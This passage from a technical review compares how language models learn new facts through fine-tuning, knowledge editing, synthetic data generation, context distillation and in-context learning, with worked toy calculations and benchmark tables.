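Their explanation concerns how the model divides its attention between the subject and the type of question. Asked for the occupation of Edwin Wallock, an obscure actor, a model can look up Wallock or just give a common occupation. In a one-layer transformer, they prove that a training step changes the balance in proportion to

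relevance of the subject − relevance of the question type

where a token's relevance is how strongly its stored information favours the right answer over the model's current prediction. If the model has stored little about Wallock, "occupation" does more to predict "actor" than his name does. The step then moves attention towards "occupation", and this affects every question about occupations because the same weights handle all of them.

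Made-up numbers show why obscure facts suffer most. Let α be the share of attention on the subject. The right answer scores αS, where S is the strength of the stored fact, and a common but wrong answer scores (1 − α) × 2. Suppose training lowers α from 0.6 to 0.4:

| Stored fact | Right and wrong scores at α = 0.6 | Right and wrong scores at α = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Famous (S = 8) | 4.8 and 0.8 | 3.2 and 1.2 |
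| Obscure (S = 2) | 1.2 and 0.8 | 0.8 and 1.2 |

The model still answers correctly about the famous person but now gets the obscure one wrong, even though its stored knowledge is unchanged. Ghosal and colleagues' experiments fit this. Training on either half of the data led to similar scores on the most popular fifth of test subjects, and the gap grew as they added less popular ones. Llama also attended more to the subject after training on popular facts.

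### When names overlap

Kaplan and colleagues repeated Gekhman and colleagues' experiment with newer open models from 2024, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, ranging from 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They mainly report results for the smallest model, which they trained on 8,000 facts it could already recall reliably and 8,000 it could not recall. They tested it on other facts it could recall reliably before training. Accuracy on these reached 93% while the model was learning the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the new facts. When the training data contained only facts the model could already recall, accuracy stayed at about 96%.

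The attention explanation doesn't fit this result well, because the model forgot as much when training changed only the feed-forward layers and left the attention weights fixed as it did with full training. But the model had to store new facts in this experiment, whereas Ghosal and colleagues used facts from pretraining, so the two results may reflect different problems.

To look for another cause, Kaplan and colleagues taught the model which country each invented place was in. Some places had names made from parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena" (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had codes such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds completely. With a million new facts, its score on real places fell by 39 points after learning the name-like places, but by at most 4 after learning the codes. Limited capacity can't explain that difference, since the number of facts was the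 same, and a general habit of guessing can't either, since both kinds of place were equally unfamiliar.

The toy model used earlier for the reversal curse gives a possible reason. If a training step on "Bergadena is in Greece" raises the score of Greece for Bergadena by c, it also raises the score of Greece for Milan:

change in score(Greece | Milan) = c (u_Milan · u_Bergadena)

The more similar the two names are inside the model, the more Milan moves towards Greece. Partly scrambled names, which overlapped less with real ones, caused less forgetting. With 10,000 new facts, the loss was 2.1 points for codes, 3.8 and 7.2 for two levels of scrambling, and 10.3 for unscrambled name-like places. The equation predicts the order of these losses but not their sizes. The codes caused little forgetting even though their similarity to real cities was 0.45, compared with 0.71 for the name-like places.

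This is a problem for training on real documents, because new people and companies usually have ordinary names. Kaplan and colleagues greatly reduced the damage in their tests with a method called self-distillation. They first trained the model for one pass on known facts and kept a frozen copy. For the rest of training, they penalized the model when its predictions moved away from the copy's. The loss of old facts shrank from about 15 points to about 2, and the model learned nearly as many new facts as it did without the penalty. LoRA, weight decay and penalties on changes to the weights all helped much less.

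The effect was smaller on more ordinary training data. After fine-tuning on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of general instructions and responses, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's factual accuracy was 7.4 points below its peak but only 2.6 points below its starting level. With self-distillation, it ended 3.1 points above its starting level.

### Ripple effects

A model that learns a new fact should also update the facts that follow from it. For example, when Lionel Messi joined Inter Miami, the league he played in also changed. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) calls these consequences ripple effects and introduces RippleEdits, a benchmark of 5,000 changed facts, to test them. The benchmark is meant for knowledge editing, which often rewrites selected feed-forward weights instead of using ordinary fine-tuning.

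In one of their examples, the edit gives the musician Prince a new brother, Nicholas Carminowe. They check six things, four of which should change and two of which should stay the same. *SUIT* (2025) reports scores on 100 edits about popular subjects for MEMIT, an older editing method, and for two newer ones, AlphaEdit and SUIT:

| What the test asks | Example | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | SUIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
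| Logical consequence | Who is Carminowe's brother? | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| A fact about the new answer | What do Prince's siblings do for a living? | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Reaching the subject indirectly | Who are the siblings of Paisley Park Records' founder? | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Another name for the subject | Who are Prince Roger Nelson's siblings? | 0.13 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Other answers stay | Is Tyka Nelson still his sister? | 0.07 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
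| Other facts stay | Who is his mother? | 0.22 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

Scores of exactly 0 or 1 may mean that some tests had few usable questions. Still, the newer methods mostly got better at preserving other facts and improved far less at drawing logical consequences. *ChainEdit* (2025) also calls logical consequences the hardest part of the benchmark.

In the original study, Cohen and colleagues tested three editing methods on five models. The methods usually changed the fact itself but did poorly on most of the other tests. Stating the new fact in the prompt gave the best scores, though these also left plenty of room for improvement. Larger models handled the consequences of an edit better. Edits to popular subjects led to more logical errors, perhaps because the model knows more facts about them that have to change.

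Many of the benchmark's edits are deliberately false, which makes some of the right answers debatable. For example, a model given the edit that Rome is in France may not have failed to reason if it still answers that people there speak Italian. This problem affects both stating the fact in context and editing the weights, so it shouldn't change which method performs better.

*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) reports the same weakness after ordinary fine-tuning. Its test questions required two facts. Fine-tuning had changed the first, and the model already knew the second. For example, a model might learn that a company has a new director and then have to say where that director was born. Accuracy was about 30% for three models, and CaKE, a specialized editing method, did no better. That is close to the 20% that Balesni and colleagues found when models had to combine a new fact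 with one from pretraining. The explanation is also similar: training stores the director's name as an answer to produce, but doesn't make it available for looking up the next fact.

Stating the fact in context doesn't always solve this. *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) reports that editing the weights and editing the context both changed the fact itself, but models did much worse with either method when a question took several steps. The gap was larger in smaller models.

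Updating a model's weights can work better when the training covers more than the bare fact. According to *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026), Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 models used new knowledge better when they had trained on it as background stories instead of isolated facts. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) describes a method that edits all the changed facts in a chain together. On Llama 3 8B, it scored 9.4% higher than the best earlier method, and its lead was largest on the longest chains. But someone must first work out which facts need changing, and the score only measures whether the new answer has become more likely than the old one.

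### What it costs to make knowledge last

Knowledge in the weights lasts beyond the session and takes up no space in the prompt, which could justify some forgetting. In work by Kaplan and colleagues, ordinary fine-tuning taught the model about 7,600 of the 8,000 new facts and lowered accuracy on similar well-known facts by 15 points. By a rough calculation, the model lost more facts than it gained if it started with more than about 50,000 such facts. With self-distillation, that threshold rises to about 370,000.

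These numbers are representative only if the test facts are typical, and other kinds of facts may suffer less. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge that some of the forgotten facts may also still be in the weights, because training can damage a model's ability to recall a fact without erasing it. Davidson and colleagues found something similar when their models could still recognize answers they no longer produced, though a user who asks an open question gets a wrong answer either way.

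Later training can also erase the new knowledge, just as adding that knowledge erased older facts. An operator who updates a model every month therefore has to protect the facts added each month from the next month's training.

Text in the prompt can also interfere with what a model already knows. Yuan and colleagues put ten questions with wrong answers in the prompt and then asked about other facts. The largest LLaMA model (65 billion parameters) saw its score fall from 52.5% to 29.5%, and it did worst when the wrong answers contradicted facts it knew. The same kind of prompt hardly affected the 7-billion-parameter version, but that model scored only 10.8% after they fine-tuned it on 5,000 questions with wrong answers, compared with 28.8% after training on correct ones. Because fine-tuning used far more wrong answers than the prompt did, this doesn't show that it is more harmful per example.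 But undoing the damage from fine-tuning requires retraining the model rather than just removing the prompt.

Retrieving new facts for each question avoids permanent damage to the model but requires longer inputs. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* compared a method that retrieves both facts and worked examples with a model that had trained on the facts. The retrieval method needed an average of 775 input tokens, and the trained model needed 32. However, an operator can add or delete a fact in the retrieval store with almost no effort.

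## Can the two routes be combined to close the gap?

In-context learning and fine-tuning can be combined in either order. A model can draw conclusions from a text in its context, and fine-tuning can then store those conclusions in its weights. Alternatively, fine-tuning can store the text first, and the model can write out what it remembers when it receives a question. Methods like these have closed much of the gap on some tests, and nearly all of it on simple questions about short passages. But they all require someone to anticipate the questions, or at least the kind of reasoning they will need, at training time.

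### Writing out the connections in a document

Small-scale augmentation had already helped Gemini use nonsense facts. *Synthetic continued pretraining* (2024) applied the idea to 265 real articles, averaging about 5,000 tokens, from a reading-comprehension benchmark called QuALITY. Its method, EntiGraph, works in three steps:

1. A language model reads an article and lists its entities, such as the people and places in it.
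2. The model writes new text about how these entities are related, one combination after another.
3. A different model trains on all of this text by continued pretraining.

Yang (2026) explains in *Continually Self-Improving AI* that the articles contained only 1.3 million tokens. GPT-4 wrote 455 million tokens of new text, about 350 times as many.

An article with 30 entities has 435 possible pairs, and its author discusses only some of them. Suppose a story mentions early on that a captain owns a ship, and much later that the ship was carrying stolen medicine. Text about the captain and the medicine has to spell out the connection. A model that trains on this text can store the connection as a single fact, so it doesn't need to combine two facts it learned separately. Balesni and colleagues found that models couldn't combine such facts without writing out the steps.

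Llama 3 8B, a 2024 model, answered 39.49% of the multiple-choice questions about the articles before this training and 56.22% after it, both times without seeing the articles. Accuracy rose by roughly the same amount each time the quantity of synthetic text doubled. The paper explains this with a mixture of exponential curves. In a simplified version, if connection i comes up at a rate of rᵢ per token, the chance that it has appeared at least once in n tokens is

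1 − e^(−rᵢn)

Obvious connections appear often, so they turn up early. Obscure ones are rarer, and each new batch of them takes several times as much text as the last. Accuracy was still rising at 455 million tokens, though it should level off once no new connections remain. Only rephrasing the articles helped much less as the text grew, because a paraphrase adds no new connections.

With EntiGraph, GPT-4 does the reasoning, and gradient descent stores what GPT-4 wrote in another model's weights. The method doesn't require anyone to guess the test questions, but it assumes that the useful conclusions are about relations between entities.

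### Learning what to train on

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025) introduces SEAL, a method for finding which text is worth training on. Qwen2.5-7B, a 2024 model, reads a Wikipedia passage from the question-answering dataset SQuAD and writes a list of its implications. The model then trains on the list and answers questions about the passage without the passage in its prompt. Reinforcement learning uses the accuracy of these answers as a reward, so the model becomes more likely to write lists that improve accuracy. After two rounds, the model's text worked better as training data than text by GPT-4.1, a much larger model. SEAL reached 47.0% accuracy when the model trained on one passage at a time and 43.8% when it trained on 200 together.

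However, SEAL needs questions and answers to calculate the reward, and it starts from instructions that its developers wrote. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) relaxes the second constraint by having the model write its own instructions.

Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, also leave that choice to the model. The model proposes ways to study a particular document, such as paraphrasing it or drawing analogies, and then carries them out. Models with 8 billion parameters trained this way scored 66% on a Wikipedia-based subset of SimpleQA, a test of factual questions, and 26% on FinanceBench, a test of financial questions. Judging from the relative gains they report, plain fine-tuning must have scored about 16% and 10%.

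A simpler method does about as well or better. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SPA*, repeatedly give a model the same seven prompts, which ask for things like key concepts, implications, a case study, a discussion between two readers or a teacher's explanation. For each benchmark, they matched the amount of training text across the methods they ran themselves, and took the EntiGraph score from its own paper:

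| Training text | SQuAD (Qwen2.5-7B) | QuALITY (Llama 3 8B) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3% | 39.3% |
| Rephrasings | 86.9% | – |
| Questions and answers | 89.6% | 52.3% |
| SEAL | 74.2% | – |
| EntiGraph | – | 56.2% |
| Active Reading | 90.3% | 51.8% |
| SPA | 91.3% | 57.0% |

With the passages in context, Qwen2.5-7B scored 91.4% on SQuAD, so training on SPA's text closed almost all of the gap. But rephrasing alone came within five points, because SQuAD answers are short and copied from a short passage. The questions mostly test whether the model can recognise a reworded fact, and they require little inference.

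Accuracy depended heavily on the amount of synthetic text. Tang and colleagues report 58.2% accuracy with five pieces of synthetic text per passage, the number used for SEAL, and 70.7% with 27. SPA reached 87.7% with about 590 pieces and 91.3% with 3,200. SEAL did best with little text but soon stopped improving. Its reinforcement learning had rewarded a narrow style of writing, and the outputs became very similar. A compression program could shrink SEAL's text to about a nineteenth of its size, compared with less than a quarter for SPA's.

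The best choice of prompts also depends on the questions. A subset of the prompts tuned on SQuAD scored slightly higher than all seven on SQuAD, but slightly lower on QuALITY. So although SPA doesn't use the test questions, its developers still have to guess which kinds of text will be useful.

Generating and training on this much text takes a lot of compute. SPA turned the 200 SQuAD passages, about 30,000 tokens, into 120 million tokens. If writing a token takes as much compute as reading one, then by the earlier rule of thumb, writing this text and training on it once takes as much compute as answering 16,000 questions with all the passages in context. If a search program could always find the right passage, the model would need to read only that one, and the same compute would answer over 3 million questions.

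### Does the knowledge come from a stronger model?

GPT-4, which generated the EntiGraph text, is far more capable than Llama 3 8B, so some of what Llama learned from that text may not have come from the articles. GPT-4 can add background knowledge or draw implications that the smaller model would miss.

The SQuAD results show that a stronger model isn't always needed to write the training text, since Qwen2.5-7B wrote all of its own. It can't have gained any outside knowledge from that text. Training only let it use the content of the passages without having them in context.

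QuALITY is harder, and there the writer matters more. Tang and colleagues compared several writers using 27 million tokens of text, with these scores for Llama 3 8B:

| Prompts | gpt-oss-120b | GPT-4o | GPT-4-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | 47.5% | 51.3% | 53.0% |
| SPA | 52.3% | 55.5% | – |

Replacing gpt-oss-120b with a stronger model to generate the training text added about 3 to 6 points, and replacing the question-and-answer prompt with SPA's prompts added 4 to 5. Llama gained at least 8 points even with the weakest combination. But gpt-oss-120b is much stronger than Llama 3 8B, so the table can't show how much Llama could have gained from training on text it generated itself.

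SPA prompts the writer to keep to the source, which makes outside facts less likely but doesn't rule them out. A useful check would be to have the same writer produce the same amount of text from the titles alone. Any improvement from training on that text would come from the writer's own knowledge.

### Training a model to answer as if it had the document

Context distillation trains a model without a text in context to predict as it does with that text in context. The same model plays two parts. As the teacher, it has text c in its context and answers question x. As the student, it gets only the question. Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, write the loss as

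loss = KL( p_θ(y | x, c) ‖ p_θc(y | x) )

Here y is the answer, θ the original weights and θc the student's weights. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. Gradient descent changes only θc.

Suppose that, with the sentence about Daphne Barrington in context, the teacher gives the title of her work a probability of 0.95, and without it the student gives 0.001. If we treat all other answers as one, the divergence is

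0.95 × ln(0.95/0.001) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.999) ≈ 6.4

The student never has the sentence in context, so contextual shadowing can't shrink this error. The student also learns from all of the teacher's probabilities, which show how plausible the alternatives are. But it learns the teacher's mistakes as well. If the teacher overlooks a rule in a manual, distillation trains the student to answer as if the rule weren't there.

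Distilling a passage into the weights also requires questions to train on. Charakorn and colleagues tested how much the choice of questions matters on 100 SQuAD examples, using Gemma 2 2B, a 2024 model. When they distilled each passage using the test question, the model scored 98.8% as high as it did with the passage in context. With questions written by another model, it reached 50.6% after training on 20 of them and 65.0% after training on 100, which took more than ten minutes per passage. The weights could evidently hold the answer, so most of the loss came from not knowing the user's question in advance.

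*Cartridges* (2025) uses the same kind of training to produce a small key-value cache, leaving the model's weights unchanged. A model writes questions about a document, and gradient descent adjusts the cache entries until the model answers from them as it would from the full text. The operator then loads the trained cache whenever someone asks about that document. For Llama-3-70B, a trained cache of 2,000 entries would take up about 0.7 GB, versus 42 GB for a full context of 128,000 tokens.

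Developers try to anticipate later use in their instructions for writing the questions. One instruction is to cover names, dates and other details. Another is to write questions that combine the document with outside knowledge. For example, if the document only names the companies acquired this year, a question might be when those companies were founded. Fine-tuned models often fail at this kind of question, so it makes sense to train them on it in advance.

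### Turning a document into weights in under a second

Doc-to-LoRA avoids training on each new document by training another network, called a hypernetwork, to produce the weight change. Charakorn and colleagues trained theirs on about 3.2 million passages, mostly with ten generated questions each, using the distillation loss. Once it has been through this training, it handles a new document as follows:

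1. The language model reads the document once, and the hypernetwork takes the activations from each layer.
2. For each layer, the hypernetwork produces the two thin matrices of a LoRA adapter.
3. The software adds the adapter to the model's feed-forward layers and discards the document.
4. The model answers questions with the adapter in place.

The hypernetwork is trained with gradient descent to store documents in a model's weights, and it then stores each new document in a single forward pass. It splits long documents into chunks and combines the resulting matrices. Because it changes the weights without running gradient descent on the new document, it falls somewhere between in-context learning and fine-tuning.

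The table compares its results on three sets of questions about long documents with ordinary distillation. Scores measure word overlap with the right answer, relative to Gemma 2 2B with the document in context (cut short where necessary). Time and memory are for storing a document from 2WikiMultihopQA:

| Method | 2WikiMultihopQA | MultiFieldQA | QASPER | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
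| Distillation on the test question | 90% | 104% | 95% | 40 s | 7.8 GB |
| Distillation on 25 generated questions | 75% | 53% | 48% | 465 s | 59.9 GB |
| Doc-to-LoRA, one layer at a time | 84% | 49% | 54% | 0.6 s | 3.8 GB |
| Doc-to-LoRA, all layers at once | 86% | 48% | 53% | 0.2 s | 11.5 GB |

Doc-to-LoRA is much faster than distillation. It is about as accurate as distillation trained on generated questions, or better, but less accurate than distillation trained on the test question itself, which an operator wouldn't know in advance. On two of the three datasets, it reaches only about half the score the model gets with the full document in context. The 2WikiMultihopQA result is less impressive than it looks, because the model scored only 0.34 out of 1 there even with the document in context.

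The memory savings come mainly after the documents have been stored. When answering questions about them, the model needed less than 100 MB of extra memory, compared with around 1 GB for the full context. In another test, Charakorn and colleagues hid a four-digit number in up to 128,000 tokens of irrelevant text. Reading the text took more than 12 GB of extra memory, while the adapter took less than 50 MB. Recall stayed nearly perfect up to about 40,000 tokens, five times the model's normal window, but one number is much easier to remember than a whole document.

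An adapter can also interfere with unrelated questions. When the hypernetwork stored only the sentence "You are a useful assistant", the model's score on SQuAD questions without their passages fell from 0.201 to 0.096. Distillation on ten generated questions caused no such drop. The hypernetwork was trained only on questions about the stored text, and Charakorn and colleagues suggest that this caused the interference. An operator would therefore have to load the right adapter for each question, which brings back some of the work of a search system.

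Later methods haven't closed the gap. The adapter generator in *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) does better than earlier ones on questions about documents, but still worse than giving the model the full context. *Internalizer* (2026) extends the approach to DeepSeek v4 Flash, which has 284 billion parameters, and to documents of up to 4,096 tokens. With an adapter, the model predicted 84.9% of a document's tokens correctly, about 22 points more than without one. But the model was given the correct preceding tokens for each prediction, so this resembles the repeating test, and the paper leaves real tasks for later work. *vSFT* (2026) changes an agent's weights during use, through adapters generated from a supervisor's written feedback.

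### Reasoning from stored facts

Instead of preparing conclusions in advance, a model can recall what it knows when a question arrives and reason from that. Writing a fact down puts it back in the context, where models are better at combining it with others. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, trained Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, to do this in three stages:

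1. They fine-tuned it on 7,140 short documents about a nonsense version of the animal and object hierarchy. They also trained it on the same number of documents about a second hierarchy, with new names and some different properties.
2. A separate Gemini model wrote examples of good reasoning for ten questions about the first hierarchy. It knew the right answers, and the examples showed how to recall relevant facts, question oneself and check possible answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash trained on these examples.
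3. Reinforcement learning on 974 prompts, again about the first hierarchy, rewarded correct answers after reasoning.

The tests were stricter than the original ones for this hierarchy. The model had to list every correct answer to a question without seeing the documents, and it lost marks for both omissions and false answers. Plain fine-tuning and augmentation did poorly at first, so Chaudhry and colleagues also trained those models with reinforcement learning, but without written reasoning. The extra training alone is therefore less likely to explain the advantage of reasoning.

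On syllogisms, reasoning from stored facts did about as well as having the whole dataset in context. It also clearly beat augmentation when the model could reach a reversed fact through other facts, and when the question was about a category with only one stated fact. As in the experiments by Balesni and colleagues, the model could connect separately stored facts by writing them out.

The model reasoned almost as well about the second hierarchy, although its training in reasoning had covered only the first. Augmenting the first hierarchy did not help with the second. That part of the comparison is a little unfair to augmentation, which could have helped if the researchers had applied it to the second hierarchy as well. But it does show that augmentation has to be repeated for each new body of text, while training in reasoning from memory can carry over to new text.

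This is a fairly modest form of transfer, however, because the two hierarchies had the same shape and the same kinds of questions. The developers still had to anticipate which kinds of reasoning would be useful, though not which facts the model would reason about. The model also has to repeat the reasoning for every question, whereas an augmented model has already stored the conclusion.

### Why reversal still needs guessing

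Reasoning helped much less when a question could only be answered by reversing a fact. On these questions, which were about the second hierarchy, it did better than augmentation but still far worse than in-context learning.

Chaudhry and colleagues fine-tuned the model on statements about the invented celebrities that put the name first, then trained it to reason about 30 of the reversed facts and tested it on 30 others. The plain fine-tuned model failed even with 16 attempts. The reasoning model did better, and improved with more attempts, but its accuracy on a single attempt was low.

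In one successful answer, for example, the model was asked for the record-breaking free-diver who swam with the Kraken. It recalled one celebrity after another and checked each description: Cassidy Hammond was an architect, Tessa Montgomery raced hoverboards, and so on. Each check went forward from a name to its description, as in the earlier multiple-choice tests, but here the model had to supply the names itself.

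In rough terms, if the model proposes names at random,

chance of success = (names tried ÷ names stored) × chance of checking correctly

If the model had 120 stored names, made 20 different guesses and used checks that work 80% of the time, it would succeed in about 13% of attempts. Among millions of real people, random guesses would almost never work, so the description would have to suggest a small group of candidates, such as famous free-divers. The model must also be able to produce the right name. Chaudhry and colleagues prepared for this by including 120 training examples in which the model had to output a random name from the dataset.

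The checks can also fail, because the model may recall a description incorrectly and reject the right person. With the facts in context, it can match the description directly instead of guessing and checking from memory.

### Rewarding recall from new documents

The remaining methods train the model to recall facts from new documents before it answers. *From Memorization to Absorption* (Hou, An and colleagues, 2026) does this with Qwen3-4B, a 2025 model. The model first trains on simple questions and answers that it wrote about each sentence in the documents. It then writes broader questions and answers with a whole document in context. Finally, reinforcement learning rewards it for recalling relevant facts and answering correctly without the document.

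Ordinary reinforcement learning fails on facts that the model hasn't yet learned. The model tries a question several times, and the training program compares each attempt's reward with the average. If all the attempts are wrong and earn the same reward, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing. Hou and colleagues therefore add the answer written with the document in context. Suppose eight wrong attempts each earn 0.5 for using the right format, and the added answer earns the maximum of 2:

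average = (8 × 0.5 + 2)/9 ≈ 0.67

advantage of the added answer = 2 − 0.67 ≈ 1.33

Training now pushes the model strongly towards the right answer. Once seven of its eight attempts are right, the advantage falls to about 0.17, and the model learns mostly from its own successful attempts. Combining the model's attempts with an answer from outside is called mixed-policy reinforcement learning.

On documents about subjects the model knew almost nothing about, the scores were:

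| Method | Single facts | Several facts at once | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B without the document | 11.4% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Best earlier training method | 54.5% | 11.4% | 7.1% |
| Mixed-policy training | 52.5% | 21.2% | 31.7% |
| Qwen3-4B with the document in context | 76.5% | 34.8% | 36.6% |

Mixed-policy training made little difference on questions about single facts, but it brought scores on questions that required inference close to the in-context score. Training the earlier methods for longer didn't close the gap between them and mixed-policy training. Part of the gain may come from recalling facts before answering, which makes it easier to work out, for example, someone's age from two dates. Hou and colleagues compared several training algorithms, but they didn't compare answers with and without this recall step.

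The in-context score is also a low target, because Qwen3-4B is bad at using these documents. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a stronger model, scored 95.2% on inference with the same documents in context. After mixed-policy training on documents that contradicted what Qwen3-4B believed, the old belief resurfaced in at least one of five answers for 24.1% of questions, compared with 2.5% with the document in context. The tests covered only one round of new documents, so they don't show how well this knowledge survives later training.

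*RING* (Xu, Pang and colleagues, 2026) stores far more text, about 170,000 news documents from June and July 2025. It keeps the model's original feed-forward layers and adds a copy, which stores the documents through continued pretraining. A router chooses between the two for each token. Further training teaches the model to write out a relevant passage from memory and then answer, and reinforcement learning rewards both the passage and the answer. The test questions concern documents that were stored but left out of the recall training.

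| Method | Qwen3-8B, English | Qwen3-8B, Chinese | Qwen3-14B, English | Qwen3-14B, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 6.8% | 7.2% | 7.3% | 7.7% |
| Full fine-tuning | 26.9% | 27.1% | 28.8% | 31.8% |
| RING | 35.1% | 32.4% | 41.2% | 37.9% |
| Best search pipeline | 39.5% | 41.1% | 38.3% | 39.8% |

RING clearly beats plain fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning matters, since without it the 8-billion-parameter model answered only 28.4% of English questions correctly. But RING doesn't generally match retrieval, as the best search pipeline beats it in three of the four columns. Retrieval also did badly here, getting about six in ten answers wrong. The main results don't include a test with the right document in context, so we can't tell how much of the gap between fine-tuning and in-context learning RING closes.

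Xu and colleagues also report that RING is 3 to 19 times faster than retrieval, but they measure only the time until the first token. A search system does most of its extra work before that point, while RING still has to write a passage of about 200 tokens before it answers. For the smaller model, the first token took 0.4 seconds with RING and about 4 seconds with the best search pipeline. At 50 tokens per second, writing the passage would take another 4 seconds, which would eliminate RING's speed advantage.

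## Can learning at runtime improve a model's picture of the world more than gradient descent?

Learning at runtime probably improves a model's picture of the world more than a gradient step does when new information has consequences that follow from what the model already knows. In methods that combine the two, the model usually works out the hard conclusions with the relevant text in context, and gradient descent then stores them. Whether runtime learning can build new concepts from many observations is much less clear, and researchers disagree about how much longer contexts would help. Part of the disagreement is about what a model is doing when it learns from its context.

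### One attention layer and one gradient step

A model that learns in context may be running gradient descent in another form. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2023) supports this idea by showing that a single attention layer can make exactly the same prediction as a small model after one gradient step. The layer used linear attention, which leaves out the softmax, and received one example per token.

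Take two examples, (1, 2) and (2, 4), and ask for y when x is 3. Both examples fit y = 2x, so the right answer is 6. A tiny model predicts y = wx and starts with w = 0. Its loss is half the average squared error. With a learning rate of 0.2, one gradient step gives

new w = 0 + (0.2/2) × (2×1 + 4×2) = 1

so the model now predicts 3. The attention layer uses the x of each example as a key, its y as a value, and the new x as the query. It multiplies each value by the match between key and query, adds up the results and scales them:

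(0.2/2) × (2×(1×3) + 4×(2×3)) = 3

The two calculations multiply the same numbers in a different order, and the layer never has to compute w. (The published version carries a minus sign through and reverses it at the end.) The layer also subtracts the part of each example's target that it has already fitted, which leaves targets of 1 and 2. A second, identical layer then adds 1.5, bringing the prediction to 4.5, the same as a second gradient step would give.

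A linear layer can represent this calculation because one gradient step on a linear model involves only multiplication and addition. More surprisingly, the layer can learn the calculation through training. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on a stream of new regression problems, each with ten examples. The layer's predictions became almost identical to those of a gradient step, even for inputs larger than any in training, and its weights matched the construction after rescaling.

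The match was less exact in models closer to real ones. Models with several layers did better than plain gradient descent with one step per layer. They matched an extended version of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs, but only after the researchers tuned extra settings (ten for a five-layer model). That makes this match weaker evidence. A single layer of ordinary softmax attention couldn't match a gradient step. Von Oswald and colleagues expect their findings to explain only part of how transformers learn from context.

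### Why large language models may work differently

Prompts for language models rarely look like regression problems. If a prompt lists countries with their capitals and ends with Germany, the model has already learned that Berlin is Germany's capital, and it uses the examples mainly to infer that it should name the capital.

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, point out that it is easy to confuse the claim that some set of transformer weights would perform gradient descent on the context with the claim that models pretrained on ordinary text have such weights. The construction supports only the first claim, and the regression experiments trained models specifically to learn in context rather than on ordinary text. For a model the size of LLaMA-7B (2023), the construction would also need key and query matrices in which over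 99.99% of the entries are zero, and the real matrices are far less sparse.

They then compared in-context learning with fine-tuning in LLaMA-7B on four text-classification tasks, either putting up to eight examples in the prompt or fine-tuning the model on them for 200 passes. In-context learning was usually more accurate. Fine-tuning reached 36 to 49% accuracy with eight examples and 65 to 75% with 512, which was comparable to in-context learning with far fewer. An answer counted as correct only if it was the most likely token in the whole vocabulary, so some of the fine-tuned model's errors may have been formatting errors.

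The routes also changed the model's predictions in different ways. The ten most likely next tokens overlapped less between the in-context and fine-tuned models than between two prompts with the same examples in different orders. Sensitivity to order is also a problem for the theory, because a gradient step on a batch averages over the examples and gives the same result in any order. Reordering eight examples clearly changed LLaMA's in-context predictions, and the effect was larger than for two variants of gradient descent that can depend on order.

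These results are good evidence that in-context learning in LLaMA-7B isn't equivalent to ordinary fine-tuning. They don't rule out gradient descent on a smaller model inside LLaMA-7B, because Shen and colleagues could test only a few of the possible sets of weights.

### A new weight update for every token

There is also a looser sense in which context changes the weights. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, look at the feed-forward layer that comes after attention. Let a be the attention output for the current token without the context, a′ the output with it, and W the first weight matrix of the feed-forward layer. Then

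Wa′ = (W + ΔW)a, where ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ/‖a‖²

The context therefore has the same effect as a temporary edit to W. The edit is the product of one column and one row, so it has rank one, like the updates in the toy model of the reversal curse. The researchers trained a one-block transformer on linear functions and confirmed that it made the same predictions with examples in its context as with edited weights and no examples.

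Unlike the regression results, this result holds for ordinary attention and any text. But it follows from simple algebra that applies to anything that changes a layer's input, whether or not the change helps. Dherin and colleagues also describe the edits as a series of gradient steps, one per context token, but they define the loss for each step from the edit itself, not from any prediction error, so almost any series of edits would fit the description. The result doesn't show that a large model learns by reducing its errors on the context.

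The in-context edit depends on a, so the model computes a new one for each token it processes. Chlon and Huang similarly describe the cache as a weight update that the model recomputes for each query, whereas fine-tuning makes one fixed update before anyone has asked a question.

### Choosing between tasks the model already knows

Another explanation treats in-context learning as Bayesian inference. In the account by Xie and colleagues (2021), as Shen and colleagues summarise it, pretraining teaches a model many possible tasks, and the examples in a prompt tell it which one applies. Bayes' rule gives the update:

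new odds = old odds × (probability of the example under task 1 ÷ probability under task 2)

Suppose a prompt pairs France with Paris and Japan with Tokyo. The task could be to name the capital or the largest city, and the model initially assigns "largest city" four times the probability of "capital". The next example pairs Turkey with Ankara. Suppose this pairing is 99 times as likely if the task is to name capitals as it is if the task is to name largest cities. The odds for "capital" then rise from 0.25 to about 25, or a probability of 96%. A single example is enough because the model can already do both tasks. The log-odds equation that Berczi and colleagues used for their Hitler experiment works the same way.

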